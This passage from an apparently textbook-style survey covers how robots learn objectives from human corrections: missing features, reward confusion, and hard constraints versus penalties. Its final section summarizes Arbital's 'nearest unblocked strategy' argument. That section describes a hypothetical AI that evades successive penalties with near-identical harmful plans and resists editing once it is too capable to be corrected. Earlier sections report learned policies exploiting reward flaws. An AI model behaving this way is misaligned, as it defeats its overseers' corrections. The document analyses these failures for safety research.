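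A robot this cautious avoids good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that stays away from unfamiliar lava would also stay away from "a giant pot of gold." They expect robots will need to ask their designers about such cases. A robot arm that avoided every unfamiliar object would take many pointless detours, and its owner would have to correct those too.

Caution protects the person only if the robot considers a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain only by its red, green and blue values and scores it with a weighted sum of the three. Probably no choice of weights would represent what the designer wants, so even the worst case the robot considers may leave out the real danger.

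## When the robot has no feature for what the person meant

A robot can only learn an objective that it can represent. If its designers left out the feature a person cares about, the robot cannot express the true objective, a problem researchers call misspecification. Every reward function in the consistent set is then wrong, and better displays will not add the right one. The update rule for pushes still runs, and it attributes each push to whichever known features changed.

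### A push away from an unknown laptop

In an invented example, a robot arm's objective has only two features, the length of the arm's path and its height above the table. Length has a fixed weight of −1, and height starts with a weight of 0. The arm carries a cup low and straight over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm to the side. The push also accidentally lifts the arm, raising the height feature by 0.2. With a step size of 2, the robot raises the weight on height to 0.4.

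| Route | Length | Height | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, straight over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.92 |
| High, straight over the laptop | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.1 | −0.86 |
| Low, around the laptop | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1.22 |

The arm now carries the cup higher, but still over the laptop. Another push with the same accidental lift would raise the weight on height to 0.8 and strengthen the arm's preference for high routes. Changing this weight can't send the arm around the laptop, because the detour is as low as the low straight route and 0.3 longer. If the weight on length could change too, the detour would score higher than the low straight route only if that weight became positive. The arm would then be rewarded for longer routes and would take needless detours even on an empty table.

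### Estimating whether the known features explain a correction

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to notice this problem. They start from a common model of how people choose motions:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi;\theta)}.$$

The person's motion looks random under the weights $\theta$ when $\beta$ is 0 and nearly ideal when $\beta$ is large. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the weights, as a measure of confidence. If every candidate $\theta$ requires a low $\beta$ to explain what the person did, the robot probably lacks the relevant feature. This works only if the weights have a fixed overall size, because otherwise halving the weights and doubling $\beta$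 would give the same predictions.

The researchers asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every candidate set of weights.

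When the starting position changed, some of the motions that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot wrongly concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence dropped when it used all 12 demonstrations together. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed if a known feature changes along with it.

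A robot's confidence can also be low when it has the right feature. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the ideal motion under the robot's table feature dropped to the table at once. The robot's confidence was still low after a single demonstration, and it needed all 12 to learn the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

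For pushes, the robot needs an answer while the person is still holding the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate confidence from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. The robot makes a separate estimate for each feature.

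Suppose the person in the laptop example pushed with 4 units of force sideways and 1 unit upward. If only the upward part lifts the arm, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit, and the difference in the formula is (4² + 1²) − 1² = 16. Someone who wanted the arm higher might push 1 unit upward and accidentally push 0.2 units sideways, for a difference of (1² + 0.2²) − 1² = 0.04. The robot's confidence that the push was about height would be 400 times greater for the second push than for the first.

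To learn which confidence values to trust, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 more people, whom they had told what to correct. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these recordings to compute $p$, roughly the probability that its known features explain a push, and it scales the usual update accordingly:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha\,p\left(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\right).$$

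If $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary update rule, and if $p$ is 0, the weights don't change.

In a final study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. There, the new rule led to lower regret (the distance between the features of the arm's motion and the ideal ones) than the ordinary rule did (p = 0.001). The weights also shifted around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly on either measure, so the new rule's caution seems to have done little harm.

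Participants noticed that the new rule caused less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). But they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, and there was no reason to expect it to understand them better. A robot that ignores the push in the laptop example leaves its height weight near 0 and keeps carrying the cup low over the laptop. To the person, it behaves just like an arm under impedance control, whose objective doesn't change when pushed, though the person can at least still see the mistake. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could also stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every candidate.

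### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* describes what the robot could ask for. The method works in four steps:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot finds that its confidence is below a threshold.
2. The robot asks for several feature traces, each leading from above the laptop to a comfortable distance.
3. A neural network learns the feature from these traces.
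4. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0, then applies the update rule to the original push.

A few traces are enough because each contains many comparisons between an earlier point and a later one. If $\phi(s)$ is the network's output for state $s$, the training treats the probability that $s$ has more of the feature than $s'$ as

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

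A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741 such comparisons. Training also encourages the network to give all starting points the same value and all end points the same value, because otherwise the values from different traces might not match.

The researchers taught six features on a real arm and checked each one at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the correct ones, but the network learned only the general shape of a feature that penalized passing between two objects.

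One test placed the laptop where it had never been during training, much like scene B in the two-scene example. Errors were small here too, but the researchers had deliberately given traces with the laptop in various positions. If the laptop had always stood in one place, the network could have learned to avoid that part of the table rather than the laptop. Ngui and colleagues found a similar confusion when a cup stood beside the laptop.

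When the network received both the positions and the orientation of the arm, it picked up accidental correlations between them. This made the learned features for the moved laptop and for keeping away from people significantly worse, so the researchers had to train on positions or orientation separately. Giving the network only the positions of the hand and the two objects, instead of 27 coordinates, let it learn the finer details of the feature for passing between objects.

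Learning the feature separately improved the complete reward. The researchers compared this approach with a network that learned the reward from demonstrations and also had the robot's known features. The arm then planned motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, which is a stronger test than repeating the taught motion. Rewards built from feature traces led to motions that scored better under the true objective (p = 0.0001).

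Twelve people also taught features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than the researchers' own, though not significantly so (p = 0.0964), and far more accurate than an untrained network. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. But someone who has just pushed a robot arm away from a laptop must work out what they objected to before they can give a trace. The paper also notes that a feature like comfort might be too abstract to teach this way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them.

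### Rewards with no named features

A designer can avoid listing features by letting a neural network compute the reward from raw measurements. The network may then base the reward on something that was only correlated with what the person wanted. Researchers call this causal confusion, or "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning, as in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024).

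The misplaced spoon in the feeding task was one of three such failures that Tien and colleagues examined in detail:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Behavior the learned reward favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | Folding the arm and spinning fast |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | Moving the spoon toward and behind the head |
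| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | Circling the end of the arm near the itch |

In the reaching task, the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the better training motions also tended to be slightly faster, so the network learned to reward speed a little. The policy exploited this by spinning the arm much faster than it had moved in training, until the reward for speed outweighed everything else. The spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the spinning policy scored −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on it.

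Increasing the training data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 4% to 10%. A simulated running task was easier because its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. In that task, the learned reward ranked the wrong policy higher after 780 comparisons but ranked the two policies correctly after 52,326.

Tien and colleagues also recreated the problem of the missing laptop feature in a neural network by hiding some of the information the preferences depended on. In the feeding task, they removed information about where the food was. The learned reward led the robot to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spill the food, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% with that information. The network had instead put weight on irrelevant measurements, including one of the arm's joint angles.

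The robot didn't need this information to feed someone, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without it. The learner needed it only to work out why some motions were better than others. So a robot can have all the sensors it needs to do a task and still be unable to learn the objective from a person's feedback.

### Whether a richer model solves the problem

A richer model is more likely to include the right objective. In the laptop example, a network that receives the positions of the arm and the laptop can represent a preference for keeping them apart. It can also represent a preference for avoiding one corner of the table, bending the elbow or staying high, and a single push may fit all of these. The robot now has at least one correct candidate, where before it had none, but it also has many more wrong ones. This is still an improvement, because corrections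 in varied scenes can eliminate the wrong ones.

However, a richer model also makes misspecification harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that an expressive model may always contain some objective that explains the person's input, even if it lacks the right one. The robot's confidence then stays high, and it may never ask for a feature trace. They expect that ruling out every wrong objective would take many varied inputs.

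Tien and colleagues compared a reward network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, with a larger one that had three layers of 256. They measured the distance of each learned reward from the true one, where 0 means that the two are equivalent:

| Where they measured the distance | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| States from the training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| States the trained policy visited | 0.598 | 0.707 |

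The larger network was more accurate on the training data but less accurate in the states the policy visited, so a designer who checked only the training data would have picked the wrong network.

With the most data, performance in the feeding task improved steadily with the size of the network. That probably explains why the reward succeeded 97.3% of the time in the test with hidden food but only 60.3% in the main test, which used the smaller network. With little data, larger networks tended to do worse.

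In the scratching task, the researchers tried more data, larger networks, error-free preferences and removing irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed to scratch the itch. Performance improved drastically once they added a single input that indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network already had all the measurements it needed to compute this, but it had not learned to combine them.

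More recent work looks for easier ways to do that. The problem also affects the reward models that companies use to train language models, which can learn to score answers higher for their length or style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating the factors that should determine the reward from those that should not, such as length.

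Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, let people explain their choices in words. In their example, a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. The robot can't tell whether size or color matters, so it may later choose a small red box over a large blue one. The person could prevent this by adding, "because it picks up the large box."

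Their method uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector $\psi$. A network represents each motion as another vector $\phi$, and the method takes the part of $\phi$ that points in the direction of the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi.$$

Training pushes the part of $\phi$ that represents the person's stated reason to account for their choice between two motions. In one version, the rest of $\phi$ must contribute equally to the reward of both motions, and in another it only has to affect the choice less than the stated reason does. The rest can still carry information about the task that the person didn't mention.

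In simulated tests, one of which swapped the colors after training, the learned rewards were in the best cases 1.5 times as accurate as those from the comparison methods, and policies trained on them performed twice as well on new tasks. However, the reasons accompanied comparisons between motions rather than pushes. The method also depends on the language model representing size and color differently enough for the reason to separate them. Like a feature trace, a reason helps only if the person knows what bothered them. If they were worried about the papers underneath the laptop, "too close to the laptop" would teach the robot the wrong thing.

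## Storing a correction as a hard constraint or as a change of reward

Suppose a robot arm's reward includes a laptop feature, and a person pushes the arm and names the laptop as the reason. The correction could mean that crossing the laptop deserves a lower reward than the robot had learned, or that the arm must never cross it. The update rule for pushes always assumes the first meaning and lowers a weight. A robot can instead store the correction as a hard constraint and leave the weights unchanged.

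### A price or a prohibition

A robot that learns a price for crossing the laptop plans by solving

$$\max_\xi\; \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi),$$

and a correction changes the weights $\theta$. A robot that learns a prohibition solves

$$\max_\xi\; R(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\xi) \leq 0,$$

where $c(\xi)$ is above zero for every trajectory that breaks the rule. A correction then changes $c$, and the reward $R$ stays as it was.

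In the two-scene example, the person's laptop weight is −1 and each extra unit of path subtracts 0.2 from the reward. A robot with these weights carries the cup over the laptop whenever the detour exceeds five extra units. It goes around if the detour adds four units, which scores −0.8, but not if it adds six, which scores −1.2. A weight of −6 would raise the limit to 30 units, but every finite weight has a limit. Under a constraint, the arm takes the detour however long it is.

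A constraint can also leave the arm with no permitted route. If a larger laptop blocks every way across the table, a robot that has instead learned a penalty in its reward takes the shortest route and incurs the penalty. The constrained problem has no solution, so the designers must decide separately whether the arm should stop, ask for help or break the rule.

The two robots behave identically whenever a detour of five units or less is available, so the behavior displayed in such a scene cannot show which kind of rule a robot has stored.

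### Several prohibitions fit the same push

A correction is as ambiguous when stored as a constraint as when stored as a change in reward weights. In scene A, where the laptop is on the right, the person pushes the arm from the straight route to the left one. At least three prohibitions would explain the push, and they lead to different behavior in scene B, where the laptop is on the left. The table assumes that the robot's reward consists only of a penalty for extra path length.

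| Stored constraint | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Never over the laptop | Goes around | Goes around |
| Never over the right half | Goes around | Crosses laptop |
| Never over a laptop on the right half | Goes around | Crosses laptop |
| Never over the laptop and never over the right half | Goes around | No permitted route |

In scene B, the constraint "never over the right half" blocks the only safe route. "Never over a laptop on the right half" blocks neither route, so the arm takes the shorter one, over the laptop. A cautious robot might adopt both "never over the laptop" and "never over the right half," since both fit the push, but then it can't cross the table.

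Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out where this kind of caution leads. If a constraint can be any set of states and actions, the one that best explains a person's demonstrations always forbids everything the person didn't do. They developed a way to choose more sensibly when the robot already knows the reward. In their model, a person takes a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$ and never takes a forbidden one. Forbidding a tempting trajectory that the person avoided makes the trajectories they did take more probable. The best constraint is therefore

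$$C^* = \arg\max_C\; P(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ forbids}),$$

provided that $C$ forbids no demonstrated trajectory. The probability $P$ describes what the person would have done without any constraint.

In scene A, the three single prohibitions forbid the same straight route, so they tie. A demonstration of the right-hand route in scene B would break the tie. It would rule out "never over the right half," because the route crosses that half. It would also favor "never over the laptop," which explains why the person didn't take the shorter straight route.

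Scobee and Sastry's algorithm avoids forbidding everything by adding one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature. Each time it picks the constraint that forbids the most remaining probability, and it stops when another would barely improve the explanation. Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen constraints forbid at least about 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size could forbid.

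With 100 demonstrations in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the constraints the algorithm found were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so an agent would almost never have had reason to make that move. The learned constraints would therefore not stop a robot with a goal in the other direction from making the banned move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the learned constraints could match the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false.

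Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had a reward learned from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. It correctly placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle but also added three where there was nothing to avoid.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes another ambiguity in safe demonstrations. Its example is a person driving through a forest who wants to avoid hitting trees. A safe driver also never enters a position from which the car, at its current speed, can no longer avoid a tree. The paper proves that the same policies are optimal whether the rule forbids only collisions or also forbids every state from which a collision is inevitable. It also shows that an idealized version of a common learning algorithm recovers the larger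 forbidden region.

The size of that region depends on how well the car steers and brakes. Similarly, the distance a robot arm needs to keep from the laptop depends on its load. If people always demonstrated with a load that takes the arm 10 centimeters to stop, the robot may learn to keep 10 centimeters away. That margin could close off a gap that the arm could safely use with a lighter load, and with a heavier load the arm could reach a permitted position and be unable to stop before the laptop.

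### Cutting down the possible constraints

People can also teach a constraint while the robot is moving. In the method that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, a person gives corrections such as "left" or "up," and the robot uses only their direction. The robot runs on model predictive control, which means that it plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and then plans again. It knows the cost of its task, $J(\xi)$, and has to learn a constraint $g_\theta(\xi) \leq 0$, where

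$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi).$$

The features $\phi_i$ are known and the weights $\theta$ are not. The robot starts with a box of possible weights and cuts it down as in Jin and colleagues' method for rewards, planning each time with the weights at the center of the remaining set. If the person gives a direction $a_i$ because the motion $\xi_i$ looks unsafe, the weights that survive are those in the set

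$$C_i = \{\theta : \langle a_i, \nabla B(\xi_i, \theta)\rangle \leq 0 \;\text{ and }\; g_\theta(\xi_i) < 0\}.$$

$B$ combines the cost of the task with a penalty for approaching the constraint boundary. The first condition keeps only the weights under which a small change in the person's direction would lower $B$. The second keeps only the weights under which the robot's current plan is still safe. Xie and colleagues assume that people step in before any harm occurs, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. If a person waits until the cup is already over the laptop, this assumption fails and the second condition rules out the correct constraint.

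Each correction therefore makes two flat cuts through the set, where Jin and colleagues' method makes one, and the same guaranteed share of the volume, $1/r$, disappears each time. If the box contains a ball of acceptable weights with radius $\rho$, the robot finds acceptable weights within

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\tau_r \rho^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\right)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

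corrections, where $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions and $\Theta_0$ is the initial box. The bound holds because the set keeps shrinking but can never become smaller than the ball.

In a test with a simulated pendulum, the constraint had two weights, the box had an area of 64 and $\rho$ was 0.02. The formula gives a limit of 16 corrections for these values. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, apparently because they left out $\tau_r$, which is $\pi$ in two dimensions. The robot needed an average of 11.76 corrections over 50 runs. When it drew weights at random from the remaining set instead of using the set's center, the average was almost the same (11.88), but the number of corrections varied more.

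The method can also indicate that the box never contained acceptable weights. Xie and colleagues prove that in this case the remaining set shrinks toward the edge of the box, so the robot checks whether its final weights lie very close to an edge. When they gave the pendulum a box that excluded the true weights, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections with its weights near the edge. This check is useful when the designers have chosen too narrow a range of weights, but it does not detect wrong constraints in the box that fit the same corrections as the right one.

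Fifteen people then taught constraints in two simulated games and on a real robot arm. In the games, a trial failed if the person gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. The arm had to pour at least 50 grams of water into a sink while moving past it, without being given the sink's exact position.

| Task | Successful trials | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flying through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
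| Simulated arm reaching through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.88 |

These numbers are small for people new to the task. Most failures occurred because someone gave wrong directions. In one drone trial, a mistaken "up" at the start left the person unable to correct the drone's path later.

The robots could succeed without learning the whole constraint. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept flying upward and people mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge. The average learned constraint matched that edge and almost nothing else. Xie and colleagues expect a drone with this constraint to fail if someone places a target below the gate, the same problem that arises when the laptop moves between scenes A and B. They recommend more varied targets during teaching.

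The pouring task has a similar limitation. Its constraint depended only on the position and angle of the robot's hand, because the researchers found it hard to write a constraint about the water. If someone moved the sink after teaching, the arm would presumably keep pouring in the old place.

### A penalty that rises at the boundary

The robot in these experiments doesn't solve the constrained problem directly. It minimizes

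$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln(-g_\theta(\xi)),$$

where $-g_\theta(\xi)$ is the safety margin and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The second term is a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.2 for each unit of path length. The margin penalty is 0.23 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.46 at a margin of 0.01. The robot will accept the smaller margin to shorten its path by two units, because this lowers the path penalty by 0.4 and raises the margin penalty by only 0.23. But no reduction in path length is large enough to make it cross the boundary, where the margin penalty becomes infinite. Under mild conditions, the planned motion satisfies the learned constraint and approaches the solution of the original constrained problem as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

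A robot can store a prohibition as a penalty if the penalty has no upper limit. Such a barrier still lets the robot accept a smaller safety margin for a shorter path, but only inside the permitted region. If the laptop has a fixed weight instead, the robot can also break the rule when the shorter path outweighs the penalty.

Another way to enforce a constraint is to attach an adjustable price to breaking it. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier. If $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and safety cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted cost, the robot solves

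$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0} \max_\pi\; V_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(V_c(\pi) - \varepsilon\right).$$

The constraint is hard if $\varepsilon$ is zero. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes it soft, so the robot may incur some safety cost as long as the expected total stays within the limit.

How large the multiplier $\lambda$ must be to make the robot comply depends on the environment. In the laptop example, the penalty for crossing must be at least 0.2 for a detour of one unit, 1 for five units and 6 for 30 units. Suppose the person would never accept a cup over the laptop, and the robot learns from a scene with a one-unit detour. A penalty of 0.3 reproduces the person's behavior there. But a two-unit detour requires a penalty of at least 0.4, so in a scene with that detour the robot crosses the laptop. The fitted penalty reflects how easy it was to go around the laptop in the first scene and gives little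 information about how strongly the person objects to crossing it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general form of this relationship. Under certain conditions, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with the reward

$$r - \lambda^* c,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier for that particular environment. They warn that a robot could learn this combined reward perfectly and still behave wrongly under new dynamics or new constraints. They also prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to generalize to such changes only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

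### Experiments that compare penalties and constraints

Within a single environment, a penalty may be all the robot needs. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) examines methods that infer a constraint from demonstrations when the task reward is known. These methods run nested searches for a cost $c$, a multiplier $\lambda$ and a policy $\pi$, but only the product $\lambda c$ affects the policy. If the robot can represent every positive multiple of any cost, it can learn the product directly and drop the separate search for $\lambda$. Hugessen and colleagues prove that this gives the same result, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

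They compared the simpler approach with a standard constraint-learning method on five simulated bodies, including a walker and a swimmer, using five random seeds per task. The constraints mostly limited how far the bodies could move in one direction. Even the basic version broke the constraints less often on most summary measures, and an improved version also earned significantly more reward before its first violation. Most of the improvement came from keeping the learned cost close to zero in the states that the demonstrations visited, which makes sense if the demonstrations are safe.

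The results varied a lot between tasks and between runs. The two approaches also used different algorithms to train their policies, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is always better. Still, their experiments suggest that the added complexity of constraint learning offers little advantage when the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

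The advantage may appear when the environment changes. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learning a constraint with learning a correction to a known reward in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate the risk with two paths, and the more rewarding one passes through an unsafe state. The expert takes the safe path, so the robot learns a penalty for the unsafe state. The penalty in this version is 1.2, one of many values that fit.

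| Environment and score | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Original, known reward | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Original, with penalty | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| New, known reward | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| New, with same penalty | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The penalty works in the original environment, but small changes in the rewards make the unsafe path score higher in the new environment. A hard constraint on the unsafe state would keep the robot on the safe path in both environments.

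Yue and colleagues prove that a penalty can fail in this way whenever the new rewards and dynamics raise the unsafe action's value, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin by which the penalty had kept it below them. For a hard constraint, they prove that every cost function consistent with the expert's behavior prevents a forbidden action in the new environment, as long as the action was forbidden and tempting in both environments. If the action was not tempting, nothing about the ban can be inferred from the expert's behavior, as with the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed.

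This guarantee covers only the overlap between the forbidden regions of the two environments. If a laptop moves from the right side of a table to the left, there may be no overlap. The guarantee also does not hold for soft constraints, although Yue and colleagues argue that a learned cost still withstands changes in the task reward better than a fixed penalty does. A safe robot can still perform badly if its learned constraint forbids too much. Yue and colleagues have a separate result on optimality, which requires the old and new dynamics to be similar.

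Learning a constraint also appears to take more data. Yue and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of samples each approach needs, and the limit for constraints is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 100. The extra samples go toward estimating which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more reward. Since these are upper limits, they don't show that a constraint really takes 100 times as much data.

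In four simulated grids, the penalties converged faster than the constraints. Yue and colleagues then doubled the chance of a random move and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. With the learned penalties, the robot entered forbidden squares, while with the learned constraints it stayed safe and earned about as much reward as the expert. Raising the reward without moving the forbidden squares is close to the worst possible test for a fixed penalty. Moving the forbidden squares or changing how quickly the robot can stop would be a harder test for the constraints.

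Hugessen and colleagues suggested a partial answer to this problem, in which a robot learns a cost function by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, then treats it as a constraint in a new task and computes a new multiplier. The multiplier then rises with the length of the detour, and the robot loses nothing by learning the cost function in the simpler way. The failures that Yue and colleagues describe arise when the robot keeps the old multiplier.

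However, a new multiplier doesn't help if the cost penalizes the wrong feature. After the push in scene A, the robot in the two-scene example has weights of −0.5 on both the laptop and the right half. If it treats these penalties as a cost with a limit, both routes in scene B have the same cost, so no limit rules out only the route over the laptop. With a limit of zero, both routes exceed the limit and the arm can't move. If the limit is raised to 0.5, both are acceptable and the arm takes the shorter one, over the laptop.

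### What the person would accept

A hard constraint suits cases where the person would rather have the robot stop than break the rule. Scobee and Sastry give the example of an autonomous car that must not hit pedestrians, and Xie and colleagues mention a robot that pours toxic or corrosive liquids. A change of reward suits preferences that come in degrees, such as how close to the table the arm should carry a cup. Someone who dislikes seeing a cup above a laptop may still prefer that the robot carry it quickly over the laptop rather than detour around the whole room.

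A single push is consistent with either a hard constraint or a penalty in the reward. The robot could learn more from scenes with longer detours. If the person lets the arm cross the laptop to avoid a ten-unit detour, their penalty for crossing is at most 2, and a hard constraint would be wrong. If they push the arm away again, the penalty is at least 2, but they might still accept crossing to avoid an even longer detour. Corrections can never quite establish that a constraint is absolute, though they can show that it isn't, so a robot that needs to know has to ask the person.

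The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily the person will notice them. If the robot stores a mild preference as a hard constraint, it may stop in front of the laptop or make an absurdly long detour, and the person can see that something is wrong. Storing a prohibition as a penalty in the reward is harder to notice, because the robot behaves correctly until a detour would lower its reward by more than the penalty, which may first happen when nobody is watching.

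## Why a forbidden plan returns in a similar form

A robot can obey a prohibition and still do almost exactly what the person objected to. Suppose an arm plans the shortest path to its goal but is forbidden to carry a cup over a laptop. It will carry the cup along the laptop's edge, where a spill would still reach the keyboard. The prohibition removes one plan, but the robot still ranks the others by the same objective, and plans that resemble the forbidden one tend to score well.

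Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia-style article on the alignment of advanced AI, states the argument generally. If a plan $X$ scores best and designers add a penalty $P$ that covers it, the next-best plan may be $X'$, the plan most similar to $X$ that doesn't trigger $P$. The article is about systems far more capable than a robot arm, but the argument applies to anything that searches for high-scoring plans.

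### The happiness example

The article imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to administer heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans. As the AI becomes more capable, it finds new plans and the programmers add new penalties:

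| The AI's next plan | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Administer cocaine | Administering any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate system to administer heroin | Any machine forcibly administering heroin |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
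| Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |

After the last penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It later becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists, and then discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Suppose an AI maximizes an objective $U_i$ and finds a bad plan $X_i$. The programmers subtract a penalty $P_i$, making the new objective $U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$, and the best plan the AI can now find looks acceptable. When the AI gains more options, it finds $X_{i+1}$, which resembles $X_i$ but barely avoids the penalty.

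The programmers in the example have several advantages. They installed the goal they intended, they catch each bad plan before the AI carries it out, and they can edit the objective until the end. Their checks after each patch find no problem, because the next bad plan isn't yet among the AI's options. A robot arm's options can grow too, for instance if its designers install a faster planner that finds paths the old one missed.

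### The three preconditions

According to Arbital, designers should expect the problem when three conditions hold:

- The system chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a plan similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion.
- The domain is so rich that the designers can't be sure they have described every relevant plan near the forbidden one.
- The designers have no exact specification of what is valuable in the domain.

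Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works almost like the center. Chess is much richer, but it fails the third condition because a program can identify a won position exactly and its designers don't have to forbid bad moves one by one. However, the article describes a hypothetical early chess program, a very weak one, that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its designers forbade that move, the program might well move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

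An arm that plans with a learned reward usually meets all three conditions. It searches for the trajectory with the highest score, it can choose among a continuous range of paths, and its reward is only an estimate of what the person wants. An arm that replays a stored path doesn't search, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

The argument depends heavily on the third condition. The single word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. The article argues that "low-value" hides even more complexity, so a handful of labeled examples probably can't convey what a person means by "do this, but not in a low-value way." This is more convincing for an AI in charge of human happiness than for a robot arm moving a cup, because the set of paths that could wet a laptop may be simple enough to describe in full.

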